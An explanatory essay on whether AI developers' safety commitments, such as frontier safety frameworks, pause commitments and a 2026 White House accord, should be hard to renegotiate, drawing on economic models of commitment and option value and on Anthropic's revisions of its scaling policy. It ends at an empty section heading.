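# Costs of making AI safety commitments impossible to renegotiate

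## What AI safety commitments are and who can change them

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public promise to take or avoid certain actions to limit the risk from its AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models have made many such promises since 2023. In the most demanding ones, a company promises not to release a model, or not to continue training it, until certain safeguards are ready.

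A company that makes an AI safety commitment can usually rewrite it, and will most want to when keeping it becomes burdensome. Making the commitment binding would stop the company from abandoning it under commercial pressure, but would also stop the company from correcting a mistake. Some commitments will turn out to require the wrong thing, because developers write them about models that do not yet exist. How much this matters depends on what exactly the company promised and who would have to agree to a change.

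### What a frontier safety framework contains

Developers set out their most detailed promises in frontier safety frameworks, published documents in which each developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Anthropic published one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

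The frameworks follow a similar outline. The developer names a few risks, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. For each risk it sets one or more capability thresholds, meaning the level of a dangerous capability at which a promised safeguard is required. It then describes its tests and safeguards.

Developers' frameworks differ a good deal in what they require at the highest risk levels. Bengio and colleagues compared 12 frameworks as they stood in late 2025, some of which the developers have since revised. Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" risk level and to stop development at "critical". Nvidia, at its highest level, called for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee. Nvidia could therefore release a very risky model with the committee's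 approval, while Meta would have to break or change its framework to do so.

Aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits on acceptable risk, but few AI safety frameworks do. Outsiders have also done little to check whether developers comply, partly because no standard external audit exists.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which require particular safeguards if a model has a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In it, a future model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make such weapons.

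The "if" part is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent. He has in mind a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject.

The "then" part has two conditions. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It must also store the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky writes, that probably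 means pausing development once warning signs appear. A promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready is a pause commitment.

Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder than defining the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group. This would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests at the time of the primer were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but a good result doesn't settle whether it is.

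Developers therefore often leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the capability is near. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold. The commitments had some effect even though nobody had established whether the models had crossed it.

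The example also shows how much a developer can change a commitment without editing its text. Someone has to decide what counts as a substantial chance, how large the buffer should be, and when a red team (a group that tries to defeat the safeguards) has tried hard enough. If the company's own staff make those decisions, they can loosen the commitment in practice.

### How tightly a promise can bind

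Safety commitments differ in who can change them and in what happens to a developer that breaks them. The table lists five degrees, from loosest to tightest.

| Kind of promise | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated intention | The developer, at any time | Embarrassment and some loss of trust |
| Policy the company may rewrite | The developer, through its internal procedures | Criticism from staff, customers and the press, which the company can reduce by rewriting the policy first |
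| Policy whose changes the company must publish and justify | The developer, but only in the open and with reasons | The same criticism, better informed, plus a penalty for concealment if a law requires publication |
| Promise a regulator can enforce | The developer, within limits the regulator accepts; the regulator or legislature, by changing the rules | Fines, orders or other legal penalties |
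| Promise nobody can waive | No one | The full penalty every time, unless breach is physically impossible |

A single framework can mix several of these. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind's framework listed possible safeguards but let the company choose among them case by case. DeepMind said it intended to match safeguards to capability levels in a later version. Because this was only a stated intention, DeepMind would not have broken a rule if it had never done so.

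Most of the frameworks' content is company policy. Companies revise such commitments unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes in a review of AI governance arrangements, and when one laboratory weakens its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. This incentive does not establish how often they do. Some policies provide for telling the board of directors or the staff about important decisions, which at least increases the number of people who might object. However, a company can avoid breaching its policy by amending it before acting.

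A duty to publish and justify changes lets a company make them, but not quietly. There is some evidence that this would matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, found that some companies appeared to have weakened commitments over time without explanation. *Silent Revision* (2026) classifies individual framework changes by direction and by whether the developer announced them. One entry is Anthropic's removal of a commitment on deleting model weights. Anthropic's post about its revised policy said that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one, so the study classifies the removal as only partly announced. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks.

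A promise is enforceable when a person or body other than the developer can compel the developer to keep it or penalise the developer for breaking it. Turning a policy into an enforceable promise can take little formal change. When most leading developers agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Week in AI Governance* that signing considerably strengthened their existing commitments by adding an enforcement mechanism. But a regulator usually has some discretion, and can relax the promise by accepting a revised plan or declining to pursue a breach.

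The last row of the table is a limiting case, because someone can undo almost any promise with enough effort. Legislatures can repeal statutes, and shareholders can amend company charters. None of the voluntary frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared comes close to being irreversible. The nearest equivalents in AI are physical acts, such as publishing a model's weights, since the developer can never recall the copies. A developer that destroys every copy of a model's weights can no longer deploy that model, though it may be able to train another.

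### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A prominent recent agreement in the United States sits at the least binding end of this scale. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

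*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

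Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Keeping the promise may not require much change, since the companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The accord's four parts include no capability threshold or pause commitment, so a company could honour all of them and still release a model that, under its own framework, it would have had to hold back.

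The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

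The deadlines make a breach easier to see, because on 1 January anyone can ask whether a given company has hired an auditor. They add no penalty for a breach, although a company that wants the administration's goodwill may still avoid one. The signatories left room for firmer commitments, writing that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. If Congress wrote the same four measures into law, they would become far more binding, even though the companies would have to do the same things.

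### What it means to renegotiate a promise

Renegotiation means changing a promise after it is made, with the consent of whoever has the power to hold the promiser to it. This excludes breach, where the promiser fails to perform, and unilateral revision, where the promiser changes the terms without needing anyone's permission. A company that rewrites its own framework or walks away from the White House Accord has therefore not renegotiated, because no one else had a right to refuse.

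A promise can be renegotiated only if it binds to some extent, and some binding promises are harder to renegotiate than others. The phrase "impossible to renegotiate" can describe three different situations.

**No one may consent.** The terms give nobody the power to release the developer. This is the strictest case and, like the last row of the table, the rarest. Even a developer with good evidence that the promise is wrong has nobody to ask for a release.

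**Too many must consent.** Suppose the six companies and the US government had made the accord legally binding and required all seven to approve any amendment. If each party independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a plainly sensible amendment, the chance that all seven would approve it would be 0.9 to the power of seven, or about 48 percent. With 20 parties, it would be about 12 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real parties do not decide independently and can persuade or compensate one another. But when they bargain, each party can hold out for concessions, and a rival may profit from keeping a competitor tied to a bad rule.

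**The party whose consent is needed refuses.** A regulator may have clear authority to approve a change and still refuse. It may read the evidence differently from the developer, or lack the staff to assess it. It may also fear that the public will blame it for an accident after it relaxes a rule, and expect little blame for keeping a useless one. To the developer, a refusal can look much like having no one to ask, but it is less permanent because new evidence or a new official can reverse it.

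These situations call for different remedies. Naming someone who can grant a release addresses the first, and replacing unanimity with a majority vote would ease the second. If the regulator is unwilling, changing the procedure may achieve little unless it also changes what the regulator stands to lose by agreeing.

### Correcting a mistake and escaping a cost

Whether a hard-to-change promise is good depends largely on why the developer wants to change it. The promise may be mistaken. For example, the threshold may be in the wrong place or the safeguard may not work, and someone who cared only about safety would also want different terms. A binding promise does harm when it prevents such a correction. But the developer may also want to escape a sound promise because keeping it has become inconvenient, and a binding promise is valuable when it prevents that.

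Some cases are clear in principle. If new laboratory studies show that a biology quiz is a poor measure of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, replacing the quiz is a correction. Dropping a quiz that still works in order to meet a launch date is an escape. Competition produces harder cases. When a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model without safeguards, holding back puts a company at a greater disadvantage and protects the public less. The company can then truthfully say that circumstances have changed, but it can also benefit from changing its commitment. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment raised this difficulty.

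Outsiders have trouble telling an honest revision from an opportunistic one. In both cases, they see a sentence removed from a document, often with an explanation about learning from experience. Most of the evidence that would distinguish the two is inside the company, and some of it, such as detailed results on weapons, may be too dangerous to publish. Timing doesn't help much either. A developer learns most about a threshold when its models approach it, which is also when the threshold begins to restrict its business, so honest and opportunistic companies could both be expected to revise it then.

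*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found weakened commitments and acknowledged that they might reflect legitimate learning, but said that outside observers could not easily tell without change logs. It also noted that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes, which a study of published documents cannot detect. A log that included reasons would help, since it would show whether a company's revisions all reduced the work it had to do. The reasons would still be the company's own account of its motives, and an outside enforcer asked to approve a change would have to decide how far to believe them.

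## The value of being bound and the value of being free to revise

Before anyone knows whether a safety commitment is a good one, the developer making it has to decide how hard it will be to change. Economists have studied the choice between binding oneself and staying free to revise since the 1970s, mostly in work on inflation, saving and pollution. Their results show fairly precisely what the right choice depends on, though they do not settle which choice is right for AI.

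### The case for binding

The case for binding starts from time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best in advance is no longer the one the planner prefers when the time comes to act. This can happen even without weak will or short-sightedness. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that wants only what is best for society, knows how its policies work and takes the whole future into account. They showed that even this government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, because people's decisions today depend partly on what they expect the government to do later.

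One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees, even at considerable cost. The government can announce that it will never build the levees, but people who understand its position will not believe it. They put up houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

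The two-period version of the argument shows what goes wrong. The government chooses policies p1 and p2, people choose actions x1 and x2, and S measures how well society does. People choose x1 in the first period with an eye to p2. A government that picks p2 in the second period takes x1 as given and considers only how p2 affects S from then on. A government that picks p2 in advance would also consider one more term:

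(effect of p2 on x1) × (effect of x1 on S, directly and through x2)

Discretion loses nothing if this term is zero, which happens when nobody adjusts to the policy they expect or when their adjustments do not matter. Otherwise the later government ignores it, because x1 is already in the past when that government chooses its policy.

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government that is free to change its policy is tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation. Prices end up rising too fast, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

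An AI developer can face a problem much like the government's with the flood plain. Suppose it promises to release models above some capability threshold only when a certain safeguard is ready. If managers expect the company to waive the promise if the safeguard is late, they have less reason to fund the safeguard early. The safeguard then runs late, and with the model finished and customers waiting, releasing the model anyway may look like the least bad choice. A promise that the company could not waive would have given managers a reason to start sooner.

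This matters only if the developer will want a waiver. The usual reason to expect this is that precautions take money and time. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which precautions cost a team money and slow it down, and the first team to finish wins a large prize.

That is an assumption of the model, but some evidence supports it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled within a year, reaching $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This has probably increased the pressure to earn revenue from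 a finished model.

By its own account, Anthropic accepted delays even though it could have rewritten its policy, so a developer with an incentive to drop a safeguard will not necessarily drop it. But a company can more easily accept a delay of weeks than one that might make it fall behind the leading developers.

The case for binding is stronger if other people act on the promise. Kydland and Prescott use the example of patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it freely, so a government that did what was best at each moment would never honour a patent. It would also get few inventions, because inventors spend money expecting protection. People could rely on AI safety commitments in a similar way. A legislature might put off a law because the leading companies have promised to do what it would require. A rival might hold back its own model because it expects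 others to do the same. If the companies then break their promises, the legislature will have lost time and the rival will have lost sales.

The comparison with patents is limited because courts enforce patents, whereas most developers can rewrite their safety commitments. Sensible legislators and rivals may therefore not have relied on those commitments very much. If so, they would lose little by having relied on a commitment that was later abandoned, but the commitment would also never have brought the benefits of reliance, such as a rival's willingness to wait. A binding promise could bring those benefits even if the developer never came under pressure to break it.

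### The case for staying free

The case for freedom rests on option value, the value of leaving a decision open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately that year, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A planner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but building destroys the wilderness for good. If the planner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even if the planner is not risk-averse.

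The argument for keeping options open requires uncertain benefits, an irreversible decision, and a planner who expects to learn something in the meantime. A binding safety commitment can easily meet the first two conditions, since developers write thresholds for models that do not exist yet, and a commitment that nobody can waive is irreversible by design. The third is less certain. A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices make a weapon takes time, and a new model may reach the threshold before the study is finished. If no useful information will arrive before the rule takes effect, the developer gains nothing by staying free to revise it.

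Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the result for choices that are all or nothing, or where benefits rise in a straight line. It is less secure for choices that come in degrees, as commitments do. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) ask whether a planner who expects better information will always make a first choice at least as flexible as that of a planner who expects worse information. Earlier economists had found conditions under which this could fail. In one example, a firm must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, and the prospect of learning the price can lead it to buy more machinery or less, depending on how easily labour can replace machines. Narain and colleagues argue that the option-value result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. For AI, this supports a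 general presumption in favour of flexibility, but not for every rule.

Option value is an argument only against making a promise irrevocable. A developer can still adopt a strict threshold today and reserve the right to move it. The planner in these models uses new information to pursue the same goals as before, but a developer may use it to pursue a launch date. The public could then be better off if the developer were not free to move the threshold.

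### Irreversible harm and irreversible costs

Option value can also favour taking precautions early. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the cautious choice is to leave the land undeveloped, and the closest equivalent in AI may be to leave a dangerous model unreleased. By waiting, a company avoids risking a catastrophe it cannot undo, and it can still release the model next year.

Environmental economists deal with a similar conflict, because cutting pollution can require unrecoverable investments, while pollution can do irreparable damage. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, observe that irreversible policy costs favour a later or weaker policy, while irreversible damage favours an earlier or stronger one. Determining which matters more in a given case requires numerical estimates.

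Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A society can spend $2 billion now to end a source of pollution, or wait ten years and decide then. The pollution currently does $20 of harm per ton per year. In ten years society will learn whether the figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. If it has waited, it will act only if the figure is $30. A standard cost-benefit calculation, which ignores the option to wait, favours acting now, with a net gain of $0.5 billion over never acting. The table compares what society gives up by acting now, mainly the chance of never having to spend the money, with the pollution damage it avoids.

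| Case | Cost of acting now | Benefit of acting now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pollution fades by 2 percent a year | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollution fades by 1 percent a year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Pollution fades by 2 percent a year, and future harm is $0 or $40 per ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

The best choice changes when the damage becomes somewhat harder to undo. Less intuitively, the argument for waiting becomes stronger when the worst possible harm rises and the smallest falls to zero, leaving the average the same. Pindyck explains that because the average is the same, the value of waiting changes only with how much society would regret the spending if the harm turned out to be small. That regret is greater when the harm could be zero.

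The last result is a caution for advocates of binding AI rules, because it suggests that a worse worst case does not by itself justify acting early if a better best case balances it. But Pindyck assumes that harm rises in proportion to the amount of pollution and that society can still act after ten years. Neither assumption fits a catastrophe that could happen during the wait. If a released model causes mass deaths while society waits for better information, choosing a stricter threshold afterward cannot undo them.

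The irreversible loss on the other side would be a developer's position at the frontier. A developer that holds back a model loses revenue, and may lose staff and investors too, which makes it harder to catch up later. In Han and colleagues' model of the race, the main prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a team that falls behind for good loses almost everything. Gan treats the threat from rivals more mildly, by limiting the delay of any AI capability to 12 months. Both are modelling choices, and neither establishes how long a real developer could pause and still recover.

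The public has less reason than the company to care about who leads. Losing the lead harms the public mainly if the new leader is less careful, and every developer has an interest in believing that its rivals are less careful. Where that belief is correct, however, a bad binding rule could do very serious harm by holding back a careful company and letting a careless one build a dangerous model first. The risk of catastrophe would then be a reason both for and against binding.

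### A worked example

A small example can put the two cases together. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers that do not come from any published study. A developer has made a safety commitment, and the commitment has begun to bite, meaning that the company would have to give up something it wants in order to comply. Four quantities matter:

- s is the chance that the rule is still sound when it bites.
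- t is the chance that a developer who is free to drop a sound rule does so.
- H is the expected harm from dropping a sound rule.
- M is the cost of having to keep a bad rule.

A free developer causes a loss when the rule is sound and it drops the rule anyway, so the expected loss from freedom is s × t × H. A bound developer causes a loss when the rule is bad, so the expected loss from binding is (1 − s) × M. Binding is better if

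s × t × H > (1 − s) × M.

Suppose that t is 0.4, H is 10 and M is 6, with H and M in the same units.

| Chance that the rule is sound (s) | Expected loss from freedom | Expected loss from binding | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Freedom |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | Binding |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Binding |

The break-even value of s is M / (M + t × H), which here is 6 / 10, or 0.6. If the developer were more trustworthy and t were only 0.1, the rule would need an 86 percent chance of being sound to justify binding. If t were 0.8, a 43 percent chance would be enough.

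The chance s applies when the rule binds, and it can be lower than the chance that the rule looks sound when the developer signs it. A threshold that is too low will stop many harmless models, so a large share of the times it binds will be mistakes. A threshold that is too high rarely binds. Its main fault, which the example leaves out, is that the harm happens even though the developer complies.

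The example also assumes that a free developer always drops a bad rule and loses nothing by doing so. In practice, companies are slower to drop bad rules. If a free developer kept a bad rule a quarter of the time, binding would do less additional damage, and the break-even value would fall from 0.6 to about 0.53. The example also assumes that a bound developer always complies. It leaves out the benefits of others relying on the promise, such as a rival deciding to wait, which would favour binding. It assumes that the developer writes the same rule whether or not the rule will be binding, although a company that expects to be stuck with a promise may prefer to promise less. It also covers only one occasion, while a promise that lasts several years gives people time to find its faults.

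The developer and the public would put different numbers into the formula. Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of H and all of M. Binding is then worthwhile for the developer only if s is above 0.94. If the public bears all of H and a third of M, binding is worthwhile for the public whenever s is above 0.33. When s is between 0.33 and 0.94, they would disagree about whether to bind even if they agreed on how likely the rule was to be sound.

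Many people who worry about AI think that H is far more than 10. H is an expected value, so an H of 10 could stand for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 10,000. If H were 100, the break-even value of s would be 0.13, and if H were 1,000, it would be about 0.015. On that view, developers should bind themselves even to rules that are almost certainly wrong. Taken literally, this would justify nearly any restriction that had some small chance of preventing a disaster, which suggests that the calculation leaves something out.

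A very large H favours binding only if M does not grow along with it, because only the ratio of M to H matters. Arguments based on a very large H usually omit this condition. If a bad rule could itself lead to catastrophe, for example by handing the lead to a reckless rival, M is vast too. With H and M both at 1,000, the break-even value is 0.71, higher than in the original example.

People's estimates of H also differ by large factors. With s at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, binding is better when H is above 15, so someone who thinks H is 10 and someone who thinks it is 20 will reach opposite conclusions. Past catastrophes provide little evidence about which of them is right. They might make more progress by arguing about s and t, since tests of the safeguard can help show whether the rule is sound, and the developer's past conduct can help show whether it would drop a sound rule.

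### A floor with discretion above it

A developer could bind itself to a minimum and keep its discretion above that, a middle course between complete freedom and a rule that fixes everything. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out when this kind of arrangement is best. They studied a person who must divide money between spending now and saving for later. The person expects to be tempted to overspend but also to learn something about their needs, so they want to restrict their future choices without removing all of them.

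Before the time comes to spend or save, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending at that time, k is savings, and θ measures how badly they will need the money then. When the time comes, they instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. Only the person ever observes θ, so no one else can check whether a claim of urgent need is true.

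Amador and colleagues proved that if θ has an upper limit, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. A tempted person with need θ acts like an untempted person with need θ/β. If β is 0.8 and θ is never above 1.5, a tempted person with a need of 1.1 acts like an untempted person with a need of about 1.4, which is within the limit. A tempted person with a need of 1.3 acts as though the need were above 1.6, which is over the limit. Whenever the need is above 1.2, the person spends more than any possible need would justify, so the freedom to spend that much has no value.

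The best floor is a little stricter than this suggests. It takes effect at the level of need, θp, where θp/β equals the average need among all cases at or above θp. If need, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8, θp is 1.0 and the floor constrains the person half the time. If temptation is weaker, with β at 0.9, the floor constrains the person about 27 percent of the time. People who face stronger temptation should therefore accept a higher floor.

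The same mathematics applies when someone else faces the temptation. Amador and colleagues give the example of a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but also likes public spending more than they do. Under the right conditions, the best constitution caps spending and lets the government choose any amount below the cap. An AI developer is in a comparable position, since it knows more than the public about its models and is more eager to release them. The equivalent rule would set a minimum that the developer could never go below, such as a fixed set of tests before release and a basic standard of security for model weights, and let the developer decide what to do beyond that.

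Amador and colleagues show that a simple floor is the best arrangement only if the probability density does not fall too steeply as need rises. With β at 0.8, a 1 percent increase in θ must not reduce the density by more than about 6 percent. If it does, the person can do better with extra restrictions, such as removing some options in the middle of the range. This is more likely when needs cluster around a few distinct levels. A developer that mostly faces either routine launches or rare emergencies might do best with a rule that allowed only a full release or a tightly restricted one.

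The floor can also fail when θ has no upper limit. In some distributions with a high chance of extreme needs, complete freedom is best because a real need could justify any level of spending. The counterpart in AI would be an emergency in which keeping even the minimum safeguard did more harm than dropping it. Anyone who proposes an absolute minimum is in effect claiming that such emergencies cannot happen or are too rare to plan for.

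If an outside party could verify θ, the person could write a rule that depended on it, and commitment would no longer conflict with flexibility. But verification usually costs something. Halac and Yared find in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that when audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause.

In the savings model, it is clear what counts as saving, but an AI developer may not know whether a safeguard reduces risk at all. If the minimum consists of the wrong tests, it is a bad binding rule, and the freedom to do more does not fix it. The result therefore favours a minimum made of measures that are likely to remain useful whatever the developer learns, such as protecting model weights from theft, over one made of detailed test scores.

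### Two models of AI safety rules

Han and colleagues modeled an AI race to compare binding pledges with compulsory rules. Two teams compete over about 100 rounds. In each round, a team can take precautions at a cost or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. A team that always skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The researchers simulated 100 players who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

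The best outcome depends on the size of the risk. By the model's formulas, if the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent, the players as a group do better by skipping precautions. Above about 78 percent, each player does better by taking precautions, even without a rule. In between, the group does better if everyone takes precautions, but each player is tempted to skip them. A rule is needed only in this middle range, and a regulator may not know in advance which range a new technology falls into.

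Han and colleagues compared two ways of penalising unsafe conduct by slowing the offender down. In the first, the penalty applied to everyone. When imposing it put little burden on the punisher, it made players more careful in the middle range of risk, but it also suppressed risk-taking in the low range, where the group would have gained from it. In the second, two players could voluntarily pledge to be careful, and only a player who broke the pledge faced a penalty. This also made players more careful in the middle range but had little effect in the low range, whether the other player or an outside institution imposed the penalty. When penalties harmed the punisher as much as the offender, however, some players pledged and cheated anyway.

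The pledge works partly because players who are willing to pledge skip safety precautions when their opponent refuses, so refusing brings no speed advantage. A real company that binds itself unilaterally lacks this protection because it must take precautions whatever its rivals do.

Players in this model can decline to pledge, but they cannot revise a pledge once they have made it. The precautions also always work, so the model does not test what happens when a pledge turns out to be mistaken. It counts only the players' own winnings, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model. That risk would not be acceptable if the disaster also killed people outside the race. Counting those deaths would extend the range in which careful conduct is best for everyone, and so strengthen the case for compulsory rules.

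Gan models mistakes more directly. A regulator must fix the shares of computing power that an AI company devotes to customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer, before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considered 13 possibilities for how safety research might work and calculated the regret in each, meaning how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the fixed rule than under the rule the regulator would have chosen with full knowledge. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if policy does not change.

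In the ten of 13 cases where safety research does not also make models more capable, the regret was at most 0.28 percentage points. Not knowing how productive safety research would be, or whether its results would carry over to stronger models, barely changed which rule was best. Across 12 variations of the model's other assumptions, the regret was no more than 1.13 points.

The regret was much larger, between 7.2 and 10.7 points across the same variations, when safety research also sped up capability research. The regulator had promised to limit how much service customers would lose. If safety research also improves the company's products, customers lose less than expected. Had the regulator known this, it would have required more safety research. A rule that set a minimum share for safety research and let the regulator raise it later could reduce that regret, which is another reason to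 favour a floor.

The small figures do not show that flexibility is worthless, because Gan compared each fixed rule only with other rules that keep the same shares throughout. With the technology known, a rule that put more into safety research early on and less later reduced the probability of catastrophe to about 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best constant rule that took the extra computing power from customers. A regulator could write such a schedule in advance, so this gain does not require discretion. Risk can also be high when regret is low. If the danger continues after the period of rapid progress ends, one of the fixed rules leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, but its regret is low because a regulator with full knowledge could do little better under the same limits.

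Gan also kept the dangers the same in all 13 cases. The regulator could be wrong about how well safety research worked, but never about which capabilities were dangerous or how dangerous they were.

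## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

Whether it is worth binding a developer to a promise depends on how readily the developer would drop a sound one and how much harm a bad one would do. Neither can be determined from theory. Anthropic is the best-documented real case. In September 2023, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and in November it announced that it had delayed a model anyway.

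Much of what outsiders know about the promise's effects comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. He saw how the old policy worked in practice, but he has strong incentives to believe that replacing it was right.

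### What Anthropic promised

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

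When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it had hoped the original policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so finish them sooner, and would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped each threshold would give it evidence to take to other developers and to governments. It expected to need their help at the higher levels, where some safeguards looked difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. The pause commitment was therefore strictest where Anthropic most doubted that it could comply alone.

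Anthropic revised the policy three times before the rewrite, and several of these changes loosened it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was well short of a threshold. It also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, because the old schedule had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

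The May 2025 revision is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. This may be correct, but Anthropic made the change the same month it first used ASL-3 safeguards.

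All three revisions kept the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### How people understood the promise

Karnofsky regarded the RSP as a first draft. He says its main purposes were to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He never had much hope that companies would pause for long without regulation. Anthropic could always amend the policy, and it had reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if rivals did not match them.

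Many others took it as a promise to stop. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Employees also told him to hold Anthropic to the policy. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct it.

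Nobody outside Anthropic had the right to veto a change, but the revision was still slow. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025 and describes the year that followed as long and effortful. A promise that a company can formally rewrite at any time may therefore still be hard to change in practice.

### What Anthropic removed and what replaced it

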